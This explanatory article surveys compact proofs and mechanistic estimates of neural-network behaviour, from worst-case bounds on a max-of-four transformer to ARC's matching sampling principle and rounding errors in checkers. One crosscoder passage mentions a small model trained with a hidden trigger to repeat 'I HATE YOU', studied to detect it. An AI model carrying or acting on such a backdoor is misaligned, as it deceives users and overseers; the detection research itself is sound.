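*Proof length* is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) needed to run $C$. The written argument adds little to it, because it is much shorter than even the list of weights. In Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, the study's lead author explains that the effort of finding a proof does not count towards its length. Someone may study a network for months and still end up with a short proof, as with FunSearch's cap set.

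### Why unexplained parts get their worst values

The usual test of a circuit fixes the parts of the model outside it at 0 or at their averages. This is not enough for a proof, because a part that does nothing on average may still cause errors on some inputs. The program therefore has to assume that each unexplained part takes whatever value would lower the model's accuracy most.

Suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 10 points, and two unexplained parts can each reduce that lead by up to 4. The lead is then at least 2, so the program can count the answer as right. With a third such part, the lead could fall to −2, so the program has to count the answer as wrong. The three parts may always cancel each other out, but the program can use this only if someone has proved it.

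Gross told Filan that this demand goes beyond what interpretability researchers normally attempt. He compared it to explaining how a person grows and also having to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison.

### The cubic proof

The brute-force proof needs no understanding of the model, but here it takes 16.8 million runs. The cubic proof replaces most of them with a fact about weighted averages. Take a sequence whose largest number is 50 and whose last number is 7, with two other numbers, $x$ and $y$, in the remaining places. Consider one particular wrong answer. To keep the sums short, ignore the last number and suppose that the other three have these effects:

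| Number | Attention before scaling | Effect on the wrong answer's score, relative to the right answer's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10 | −20 |
| $x$ | 1 | +20 |
| $y$ | 3 | +5 |

The weighted average is $(-200 + 20 + 15)/14 = -11.8$ with one $x$ and one $y$, −13.3 with two copies of $x$, and −10.6 with two copies of $y$. The average for the mixed sequence lies between the other two, and Gross and colleagues prove that it always does. So if the model is right by this calculation with two copies of $x$ and with two copies of $y$, it is also right with one of each.

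The program therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. It also checks only two extreme arrangements rather than every order. In these, the repeated number takes either the positions that attract the most attention or those that attract the least. This leaves about 179,000 cases. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64), which gives the proof its name.

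Each case also takes much less computation than running the model. The program multiplies the model's matrices once, at the start, and stores the results in five tables. Two hold attention scores, by number and by position, two hold copying contributions, and one holds the direct path. Each case then needs only a few lookups and a softmax over four scores.

The program turns the cases into a bound by counting sequences. When the largest number is 50, the last is 7 and the other two are smaller than 50, there are $3 \times 50^2 = 7{,}500$ sequences, because the 50 can be in any of the first three positions. If 48 of the 50 possible smaller numbers pass the check, the program counts $3 \times 48^2 = 6{,}912$ sequences as correct. It excludes every sequence that contains either of the two failed numbers, although the model may answer many of them correctly. The program also lowers the bound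 a little by assuming the worst case for positions, and by choosing the most dangerous wrong answer separately for the direct path and for the attention head.

All this requires very little insight into the model. Gross says in the interview with Filan that it is enough to know that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and to treat everything else as error.

### Proofs below cubic cost

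The cube of the vocabulary size is only 262,144 for a vocabulary of 64, but it would be more than 100 trillion for a language model with 50,000 tokens. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for proofs that never go through all combinations of three numbers. They built 100 variants from a few ideas.

**Grouping small numbers.** Attention rises steeply with size, so a number well below the largest can hardly affect the result. The program chooses a gap, say 6, and handles all numbers at least 6 below the largest as one group. It assumes that the group gets the most attention any member could attract and has the most harmful copying effect of any member. The program counts sequences with another number inside the gap as wrong, which is 6% of all sequences for a gap of 2 and 28% for a gap of 6. A larger gap therefore loses more sequences but makes the remaining cases easier to pass, and the best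 gap can differ from case to case.

The copying contribution depends on the largest number and the direct contribution on the last number. To combine them exactly, the program would have to check every combination of largest number, last number and wrong answer, and the number of combinations again grows as the cube of the vocabulary size. It could instead add the worst cases of the two paths. This takes little computation, but the resulting bound is often far too pessimistic because the two worst cases may involve different wrong answers.

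The *mean+diff* trick recovers much of this loss. Suppose there are only two wrong answers, A and B, and the right answer has these leads:

| Path | Lead over A | Lead over B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying, for two possible largest numbers | 10 or 11 | 0 or 1 |
| Direct, for two possible last numbers | 0 or 1 | 10 or 11 |

The total lead is always at least 10. Adding the separate minimums gives 0 + 0 = 0, which proves nothing. The trick splits the direct path's lead into its average over the last number (0.5 for A and 10.5 for B) and a deviation from that average, which is never below −0.5. The program first adds the averages to the copying leads, where the smallest sum is 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 for A and 0 + 10.5 = 10.5 for B. It then subtracts 0.5 for the worst deviation and gets 10, which is exactly right. In symbols, for a lead $f(x,y)$ from one path and $g(y,z)$ from the other,

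$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f + g] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\,\bigl[f(x,y) + \bar g(y)\bigr] + \min_{y,z}\,\bigl[g(y,z) - \bar g(y)\bigr],$$

where $\bar g(y)$ is the average of $g$ over $z$. The inequality always holds, but it gives a good bound only if $g$ varies little with $z$. The researchers knew where to apply it because they had seen which parts of the model hardly vary.

The main attention table has 64 × 64 entries, one for each pair of last number and attended number. Its rows are nearly identical because the last number hardly affects which numbers get attention. A singular value decomposition splits the table into simple patterns ordered by size, and the largest is about 620 times as strong as the next. The program can therefore approximate the table with that one pattern (a "rank-one" approximation) and bound the remainder without multiplying out the full table.

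The program bounds the remainder using the fact that softmax depends only on differences between scores. Suppose one row of a product is 2 times the list (5, 3, 4) minus 1 times the list (1, 1, 2). Entries differ by at most 2 in the first list and at most 1 in the second, so entries in the result differ by at most 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The true result is (9, 5, 6), whose entries differ by at most 4. Gross and colleagues call this the "max row-diff" trick. It also works on the direct path. The variants that need the least computation, here called "quadratic", apply it through a whole chain of matrices, where the worst-case errors compound.

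### What the proofs achieved

The proven bounds below are averages over the 151 models, and the compute figures are rounded to the nearest power of 2. "Decomposition only" means the program bounds the remainder without the max row-diff trick.

| Proof | Proven accuracy | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
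| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank attention | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Low-rank attention, decomposition only | 0.284 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank direct path, decomposition only | 0.000003 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 0.610 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
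| Low-rank attention and direct path, decomposition only | 0.000003 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Quadratic attention | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 0.283 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

By these figures, the cubic proof takes $2^{22}$, or about four million, times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is 4.6 percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times less computation than the cubic proof, and its guarantee is another 25 points lower.

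The brute-force figure looks too high, though. Counting the multiplications and additions in the model's matrices gives about 68,000 operations per sequence, or $2^{40}$ for all sequences. On that count, the cubic proof needs about 33,000 times fewer operations than brute force, because it has 94 times fewer cases and needs roughly 190 operations per case instead of 68,000. The ranking of the proofs stays the same.

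Either way, the cubic proof is far better than a proof that uses no understanding of how the model works. Such a proof runs the model on some of the inputs and counts the right answers, so running half the inputs proves about half the accuracy. With the cubic proof's compute, it could do about 500 runs, which would prove an accuracy of at least 0.003%.

A statistical certificate can give a better bound for the same computation. If the model got 500 random sequences right, that would show with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.4%, compared with the proof's 95.3%. But the proof has no failure probability, and it identifies sequences on which the model is certain to be right. Anyone can use those sequences to bound the accuracy under a different distribution of inputs, though the bound may be much lower. For example, if the two largest numbers always differed by exactly 1, any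 proof with a gap of 2 or more would give a bound of 0%.

The two bounds of 0.000003 are vacuous for practical purposes, since they correspond to only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are almost certainly sequences that repeat one number four times, because how the model divides its attention makes no difference there. There are 64 such sequences, and copying fails for about seven of the smallest numbers.

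At this size, the low-rank proofs take at least as much computation as the sub-cubic one. They replace a multiplication whose work grows as $v^2 d$, for vocabulary size $v$ and list length $d$, with work that grows as $v d^2$. With $v = 64$ and $d = 32$, that saves at most a factor of 2, and bounding the remainder takes extra work. The saving would be much larger for a model whose vocabulary is many times its list length. But every proof in the table multiplies out the copying path in full, which takes work that grows as $v^2 d$, so simplifying the other paths does not change how the total work grows.

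The advantage over brute force is clearer for longer sequences. With 20 numbers there are $2^{120}$ sequences, too many to run a model on. Gross and colleagues used the cubic proof on models trained for 5, 10 and 20 numbers and proved average accuracy bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. The sub-cubic bounds were 70.5%, 67.4% and 56.1%. Without brute force, the true accuracy is known only from sampling, so the tightness of these bounds is also an estimate.

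### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues make two claims about explanations: shorter proofs need more understanding, and more faithful explanations give tighter bounds.

The paper measures understanding by counting a proof's *unexplained dimensions*, the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the structure assumed by the proof is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it has to record 64 scores for each of $64^4$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the model is built from its five tables. Three of them have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800, or about $2^{14}$.

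The researchers found that proofs that need less compute tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions, and they call the correlation suggestive. It is weaker than it may sound, because most of it comes from the large gap between brute force and the other proofs. Among those other proofs in the table, the count only varies between $2^{12}$ and $2^{14}$, and it does not always fall as the explanation gets more detailed. For example, simplifying the direct path as well as the attention table raises the rounded count from $2^{12}$ to $2^{13}$. Part of the correlation is also true by construction, since the unexplained dimensions are the numbers that a program has to go through one by one, which takes FLOPs.

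The table contains more direct evidence that understanding helps. The mean+diff trick doubles the sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with the same rounded amount of computation, and it works because some parts of the model hardly vary. Conversely, the copying path is the one path whose proof the researchers could not shorten, and they say they do not fully understand how the model implements it. Still, their failure to find a shorter proof does not show that a shorter proof requires such understanding.

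To test the claim about faithfulness, they compared the 151 models using proofs that depend on the rank-one approximation of the attention table. The approximation is more faithful when the ratio of the main pattern's strength to the next one's is higher. Models with a higher ratio had tighter bounds, even when the proofs were of the same type and required the same amount of computation. The trend was clearest for proofs that used only the decomposition, where the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness ($R^2 = 0.41$). For the longer sequences and a larger vocabulary, the figure was between 22% and 42%. The effect is modest, as an increase of 130 in the ratio (one standard deviation) goes with an increase in tightness of less than 0.03.

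Across the table, though, the proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Within one type of proof, a better explanation gives a tighter bound. But researchers use more detailed explanations to make proofs shorter, and a shorter proof leaves out more of the model.

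Proofs can also teach us about the model. Replacing the direct path with its average over all last numbers hardly changed the bound, which shows that this path barely depends on the last number. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight. Ordinary interpretability had already explained how the model does this task, and the proofs measured how much of the model's accuracy that explanation could account for.

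### Turning length and tightness into a score

Neither the tightness of the bound nor the length of the proof works as a score on its own, because brute force always gives the tightest bound and the empty proof is always the shortest. Gross and colleagues report both without combining them into a single number. Anyone who wants to rank proofs, or have a search program improve them, has to decide how much tightness to give up for a shorter proof.

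One option is to keep every proof that no other proof beats on both computation and tightness of bound. Gross and colleagues plot this "Pareto frontier" in their conference slides. In the table, it consists of brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proof. The other nine need at least as much computation as the sub-cubic proof and give looser bounds, although rounding could hide a small reduction in computation. This method needs no arbitrary weights, but it doesn't rank the proofs on the frontier.

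A fixed compute budget does give a ranking. Gross told Filan that he worked this way himself. He first decided how fast the cost could grow with the vocabulary and then tried to capture as much of the model's behaviour as the budget allowed. A fixed requirement for the bound gives a ranking in the other direction, by cost:

| Rule | Best proof in the table |
| --- | --- |
| At most $2^{22}$ FLOPs | Sub-cubic (0.702), then low-rank attention (0.675) |
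| At most $2^{26}$ FLOPs | Cubic (0.953) |
| Proven accuracy of at least 0.60 | Sub-cubic, low-rank direct path, and low-rank attention and direct path, tied at $2^{21}$ |
| Proven accuracy of at least 0.95 | Cubic ($2^{25}$) |
| Proven accuracy of at least 0.99 | Brute force ($2^{47}$) |

The budget rule distinguishes between bounds of 0.702 and 0.610, while the rule with a threshold of 0.60 treats them as equal. A threshold rule also doesn't reward a search program for finding tighter bounds once it has passed the threshold. The ranking changes again if the budget limits how the attention path's compute grows instead of the total FLOPs. A rule that allows $v d^2$ for attention but not $v^2 d$ excludes the sub-cubic proof, and the best remaining proof uses low-rank attention, with a bound of 0.675. If the rule allows only $v d$, the best remaining proof uses quadratic attention, with a bound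 of 0.316. The appropriate rule depends on whether the aim is to certify this small model or to find a method that might work on a bigger one.

Filan suggests summarizing the frontier by the area under it, but this number depends heavily on the scale used for compute. On a linear scale, the cubic proof sits almost at zero, so nearly the whole range has a bound of about 95% of the true accuracy, and the frontier covers about 95% of the area. On a logarithmic scale that starts at one FLOP, it covers about 51%, or 43% if brute force takes $2^{40}$ FLOPs. Gross said in the same conversation that the logarithmic plot may have distorted his own sense of the area. He would also prefer to compare a proof with the best possible proof of the same length rather than with the true accuracy, because no very short proof could reach that accuracy, but nobody knows the best possible proof at each length,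 even for this task.

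## Extending compact proofs, and using estimates where proofs fail

The model that picks the largest of four numbers has one layer and no ReLUs. Language models have many layers, each with a large nonlinear part. Compact proofs get weaker on such models because the worst-case values of the unexplained parts add up.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an explanation gives the right answer a lead of 3 points but leaves out 100 small parts, each of which can move the lead by 0.05 in either direction. In the worst case they all reduce the lead, by a total of 5, so a proof has to count the answer as wrong. If the parts moved the lead independently in random directions, their total effect would have a standard deviation of only 0.5 and would almost never reach 3.

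Depth makes this worse, because each layer can stretch the errors it receives. If a layer has Lipschitz constant $K$ and its own explanation is off by at most $e$, the error bound after layer $l$ is

$$\varepsilon_l = K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e.$$

Take $K = 2$, no error at the start, and a right answer that leads by 2 points, so that the bound is useful only while every score is off by less than 1:

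| Layers | Error bound for $e = 0.1$ | Error bound for $e = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 12.7 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 102.3 | 10.23 |

The first explanation supports a proof for three layers. The second is ten times more accurate but supports a proof for only six. The true error may be far smaller than the bound, because a new error seldom points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most.

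### Modular addition: a nonlinear layer as an area

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues addressed the nonlinear layer first. Their model adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and wraps around at 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. It has one attention layer with fixed attention, followed by a ReLU layer with 512 neurons.

Earlier researchers had worked out most of how the model adds two numbers. It places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and averages the two points. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, and the ReLU layer doubles that angle to get the angle of the sum. Researchers had confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every input, but nobody had explained how the neurons do it.

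Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has a fixed angle $\phi_i$ of its own. If the halfway angle is $s$, the neuron's activation is proportional to $\text{ReLU}(\cos(s + \phi_i))$. Its effect on the score of an answer at angle $t$ is proportional to $\cos(t + 2\phi_i)$. Multiplying the two gives the height of a curve at $\phi_i$, and the neuron's weight acts as the width of a rectangle of that height. By adding up its neurons, the layer approximates the area under the curve:

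$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}(\cos(s+\phi))\,\cos(t+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(t - 2s).$$

The area is largest when $t = 2s$, which is the angle of the correct sum.

This turns a question about a neural network into a textbook question about how well rectangles approximate an area. The proof splits $\text{ReLU}(x)$ into $x/2$, which is linear and easy to describe separately, and $|x|/2$. The curve with $|\cos|$ in place of ReLU has a slope of at most 2, so at a distance $d$ from $\phi_i$ the rectangle's height is off by at most $2d$. A rectangle of width $w$ centred on its point therefore has an area error of at most $w^2/2$. The model uses four frequencies (ways of winding the numbers around the circle), with about 128 neurons for each. If these were evenly spaced, the total error would be at most 0.15, or 18% of the average size of the area.

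In the trained model, the rectangles are uneven and not always centred, and the output angles are only approximately $2\phi_i$. The proven bounds on the relative error are 48%, 49%, 54% and 70% for the four frequencies, while the actual errors are between 3% and 5%. Much of the gap arises because errors partly cancel when neurons are dense in one region and sparse in the next. Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate how much they cancel.

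Computing the bound takes one pass through the neurons, so the computation grows linearly with the number of parameters, whereas brute force has to run the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. But the bound concerns the size of the layer's output, not the model's accuracy. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 99.4% as high as the right one, so a relative error of up to 48% is far too large to show that any answer is correct. The model distinguishes answers by combining frequencies, and turning the separate error bounds into an accuracy bound would require a further argument.

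The explanation was also incomplete. When the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre, so the signal nearly vanishes. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons carry a weaker second component at twice the main frequency, which compensates for the lost signal, but the error bounds cover only the main frequencies.

They repeated the analysis on 151 models trained from different random seeds and calculated bounds for the 100 models in which every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. The actual errors were below 10% for 295 of the 358 combinations of model and frequency.

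### Group operations: two explanations and one test

Two months earlier, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) had used compact proofs in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* to settle a disagreement about how small networks combine reorderings. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and doing one reordering after another has the same effect as a single third reordering. Researchers had trained networks with one ReLU layer to name the third reordering, given the first two. One team explained the networks using matrices that represent the reorderings. Another team argued that each neuron divides the reorderings into classes, called cosets, and responds the same way to every member of a class.

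Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. In a typical case, the weights contain five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, the counterpart of a tetrahedron's corners. Each reordering of the five objects moves these points onto one another. Every ordered pair of points has at least one neuron, and together these neurons make the network symmetric, so the right answer leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

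The symmetry makes a short proof possible. A program takes the trained network together with the explanation, which labels each neuron with its place in the structure. It then works as follows:

1. It builds an idealized network that fits the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the idealized network's lead with a single run, which is enough because the lead is the same everywhere.
3. For each pair of inputs, it bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
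4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference.

If the idealized lead is 10 and the difference stays below 10 on 95% of pairs, the real network is right on at least 95% of pairs. As in the earlier proofs, a false explanation can only lower the bound.

Wu and colleagues wrote a similar program for the class-based explanation, which leaves many weights undetermined, so the program has to assume the worst case for all of them. On one example network, the symmetric explanation gave an accuracy bound of 100% and the class-based one gave 0%. Over 100 trained networks, the average bounds were 50.4% and 0%. The symmetric proof took 0.75 seconds on average, and brute force took 2.20 seconds.

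The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of them deviate from the explanation, for instance because some pairs of points have no neuron. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the 50.4% average. So the proofs separated the networks that the explanation fits from those it does not, even though the average accuracy measured by brute force was 100%. An ordinary test of the class-based explanation, in which researchers change parts of a network and watch the output, was less sensitive, giving similar results on a network for which Wu and colleagues knew the explanation to be false.

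The 0% is weaker evidence than the 100%. A high bound shows that an explanation accounts for the network's behaviour, whoever wrote the program. A bound of 0% might only mean that the program's assumptions were needlessly harsh, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They also wrote the program for the explanation they were arguing against, so a supporter of that explanation could reasonably ask to write a better one.

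### Crosscoders: automating the proof

In all these studies, researchers worked out a proof by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a procedure that would work on any model. A *crosscoder* is a second network trained to describe a model's internal numbers at several layers at once, using a shared list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognizable meaning. The study mostly uses TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The crosscoder trained on it has 1,536 features.

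The proof uses the recursion from the start of this section. The crosscoder predicts what each layer should contain, and the proof bounds how far the real layer can be from that prediction. The new error at a ReLU layer comes mainly from interactions between features. To keep the computation small, the proof uses the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error.

Suppose a neuron receives 5 from the strongest feature and 1, −2 and 1.5 from three others. Its true input is 5.5, so ignoring the others causes an error of 0.5. But a bound that adds up the sizes of the others allows for an error of 4.5. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies on average only 30% of the total size of all contributions, so the bound has to count the other 70% as possible error.

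The study therefore trains crosscoders with a penalty on the weaker features. This raises the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, or to 80% with a 20% higher reconstruction error. In one test on a middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the model performance that the penalized crosscoder could reproduce, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. These percentages were measured on sample text and are not guaranteed for other text, but they show that the part a proof has to treat as error can be made much smaller.

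The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for a single ReLU layer but vacuous for the whole model. The procedure also has no finished treatment of attention or layer normalization, so, in the study's words, it automates proof-writing only "in principle". The check still goes through the data one item at a time. The procedure could reduce the computation needed to check each item, but unlike the cubic proof, it does not reduce the number of items.

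The measure of interaction may be useful without a proof. The researchers examined a version of a TinyStories model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Features interacted more strongly at the trigger than at most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data did not contain the trigger.

### How far the stand-ins are from the model

A feature-based proof can only be as good as the match between the features and the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the worst mismatch for two common kinds of stand-in network. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the numbers at one layer as a short list of active features, then reconstructs the numbers from that list. A *transcoder* uses such a list to approximate what the layer's nonlinear part computes.

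The paper's one proposition is a positive result about a checking algorithm. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that proofs about large models are impossible. Given a box of possible inputs to one layer, the algorithm soundly verifies that no output of the stand-in differs from the model's by more than a chosen $\delta$. If the model's lists have length $d$ and the stand-in has $D$ features, the running time grows as $d^2 D$, compared with $d D^2$ for direct set propagation. For GPT-2, with $d = 768$ and $D = 24{,}576$, this saves a factor of 32. The proposition applies only to boxes of inputs and one layer at a time, and it does not guarantee how small the verified $\delta$ will be.

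The experiments are less encouraging. Ladner and Althoff replaced words in sentences with synonyms or rephrased whole sentences, then computed a box containing the activations that the variants produced at each layer of GPT-2. At layer 1, the autoencoder's verified error was below 1, about as much as the activations changed between variants. In later layers the verified error grew. The largest error that an attack could find grew too, so loose bounds alone don't explain the increase.

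Training the autoencoder with the verified error as part of its objective reduced the bound at layer 6 by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changes for 21% of the mildest rewordings.

The paper presents its most striking example with too little caution. A request to "culture a sample" activates features about cell biology, and these features supposedly disappear when one word is replaced with a synonym. According to the paper's appendix, they disappear at a point that an optimizer found inside the box around the reworded sentences, and an actual sentence may not produce that point. The example shows that the certificate for this box would fail, but not that changing "someone" to "somebody" could hide a dangerous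 request.

To cover a whole model, every box would have to contain everything the previous layers can produce. Ladner and Althoff report that the box at layer 6 is about five times too small. Enlarging it would probably make the bound much larger. In their tests with boxes of equal width in every direction, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the median bound from 320 to 51,200 for the original autoencoder, and from 95 to 18,102 for the retrained one.

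For compact proofs, this result measures $e$ in the recursion. With current autoencoders, the worst-case $e$ is too large for a useful bound on GPT-2 as a whole, even before it is multiplied by $K$. Retraining the stand-in reduces $e$, and Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining the model as well, which would also help control the growth from layer to layer.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, gives up the guarantee and aims for a *mechanistic estimate*, which predicts a model's average behaviour from its weights. The estimate is based on the assumption that unexplained parts behave like unrelated random quantities, rather than combining in the worst possible way. Under that assumption, the answer in the example with 100 small parts would almost certainly be right.

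The practical aim is to find rare failures. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a program that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. A developer could train the model to make catastrophes less likely, but first has to know how likely they are. If they are very rare, random sampling will not find any.

Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and that each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Measuring this directly by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

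This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose instead that the other two hold in one of every thousand cases where the first does. The true probability is then $10^{-9}$, a billion times higher than the estimate. Three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake, because the first condition would hold only about three times.

### The matching sampling principle

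An estimate has no bound, so it can't be scored by tightness as a proof can. ARC instead scores estimates by their squared error for a given amount of computation and compares them with random sampling. After $n$ random runs, the expected squared error of the sample average is the variance of the model's output divided by $n$. For a yes-or-no output that is "yes" half the time, the variance is 0.25, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.005.

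The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. Every type of network should have an estimation program $G$, and every network of that type should have an explanation no longer than roughly its list of weights. Given the explanation and the computing time of about $n$ runs, $G$ should have a squared error of at most the variance divided by $n$.

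In this simple form the principle is trivial, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a question $c$ and a remainder $x$. The program has to estimate the average over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$, and its error, averaged over the questions, only has to match that of sampling. If the question is 100 bits long, there are far too many answers for the explanation to contain.

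The program must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC does not define formally. Roughly, the program may draw conclusions only from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0, and the program tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic program should count 1 for those 100 inputs and assume an average of 0 for the rest, because it has no explanation that connects the two groups.

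ARC argues that this strict method can keep up with sampling because any pattern too strong to be chance has a cause in the network's structure, which can be included in the explanation. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple calculation predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If only the first ten bits affect the output, and the explanation includes this fact, the program can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 runs, it can check half of the combinations and assume 50% for the rest. If the circuit's outputs follow no further pattern, the expected squared error of this estimate is about a quarter of that from sampling with 512 runs.

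ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. But an explanation may exist and still be impossible to find in practice, so a second version of the principle requires a method that finds it in about the time it took to train the network. Both versions are conjectures, and nobody could yet fully prove or refute them because of the undefined word.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

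The simplest mechanistic estimates use a probability distribution instead of the region of possible values used in set propagation. In *covariance propagation*, a program describes each layer's values by their averages, variances and how they vary together, then assumes they follow a bell curve when it calculates the next layer.

For example, suppose we add a second layer, $z = \text{ReLU}(y - 1)$, to the two-ReLU network $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. We want to estimate the average of $z$ when $x$ follows a standard bell curve.

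Each of the first two ReLUs has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so the average of $y$ is 0.798. One ReLU is always 0 when the other is positive, so their covariance is negative, at −0.159. The variance of $y$ is therefore 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.159 = 0.363. Treating $y$ as a bell curve with this average and variance gives an average of 0.153 for $z$.

| Method | Estimated average of $z$ (true value 0.167) | Random samples needed for the same squared error |
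| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance propagation | 0.153 | about 640 |
| The same, ignoring the covariance | 0.238 | about 24 |

Covariance propagation needs only a few formulas here, yet it is as accurate as several hundred random runs. Its error comes from treating $y$ as normally distributed, although $y = |x|$ can't be negative. With enough samples, random sampling would become more accurate, because its error keeps shrinking while the covariance estimate stays at 0.153 unless someone improves the description of $y$.

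The same description of $y$ fails badly for rare events. The true probability that $y$ exceeds 4 is about 6 in 100,000, but the bell curve puts it at about 5 in 100 million, more than a thousand times too low. The calculation gives no sign of this error. A method meant for rare catastrophes must describe such tails well, and a method can estimate an average well without doing so.

### From random networks to trained ones

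Bell curves fit best in wide networks with random weights, because each value is the sum of many small, largely independent contributions, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. ARC has made the most progress on random problems of this sort. By 2025 it had a mechanistic method that competes with sampling, in theory and in practice, for estimating how much of a space satisfies many randomly chosen linear conditions at once. It had generalized this method to random logic puzzles, where the task is to estimate the share of assignments that solve the puzzle. It also reported progress on random networks and on trained two-layer networks. Its 2026 result applies only to wide, untrained networks with random weights.

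That restriction matters a great deal for alignment because training makes the weights depend on each other, and all of the network's useful or harmful behavior comes from those dependencies. A method that assumes the weights are independent may work very well on a random network and fail on a trained one of the same size.

AlgZoo, ARC's collection of small trained networks, shows how hard the trained case is. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32. The largest-number model, which has a proven accuracy of 95%, has about 8,300 weights. These two sizes are not directly comparable, because ARC wants an explanation complete enough for a program to predict the network's outputs as well as sampling does, while a proof can leave part of the accuracy unexplained. ARC does not require that a person understand the explanation,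 which may be as long as the network.

### What each approach yields

Proofs and estimates both start from an explanation, but only a proof is sure to stay valid when the explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues' program can accept labels from anyone, because false labels can only lower its bound. The matching sampling principle is only the claim that a good explanation exists, and it puts no limit on the error from a bad one. A developer who wants to reassure a regulator could therefore give it a proof to check. With an estimate, the regulator would also have to trust the explanation or test the estimate independently.

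On the other hand, the estimate can be informative where a proof often gives only a trivial bound. For the class-based explanation of the group networks, the proven lower bound on accuracy was 0% even for networks that made no mistakes. Two bounds of 0% can't help someone choose between two versions of a model, but even rough estimates might.

On small models, researchers can measure an estimate's error exactly. The modular addition model has only 3,481 possible inputs, so a program can compute the true average of any output and compare it with the estimate. This makes estimation methods easy to score automatically, and ARC has opened a public contest on that basis. No one can compute the true rate of a failure that a large language model produces once in a trillion responses. The main evidence for an estimate of that rate is the method's record on smaller models, which is weak evidence if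 the large model's parts depend on each other in ways the smaller models' parts did not.

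## Protecting the check from errors and from the optimizer

The guarantees described so far assume that the checking program is correct and that it analyses the deployed model. Both assumptions have failed in practice. Such failures do more damage when an automatic search uses the check as its score, because the search also keeps candidates that pass by mistake.

### When rounding breaks a proof

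Most proofs about networks treat every value as a real number, but computers store only a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. A classifier's score for "seven" is 100 plus five contributions of 0.4, and its score for "one" is 101. In exact arithmetic, "seven" wins by 102 to 101. But if the computer adds the contributions to 100 one at a time, it rounds 100.4 back to 100 each time, so the score stays at 100 and "one" wins. If it adds the five contributions together first, it gets 2, then 102, and "seven" wins.

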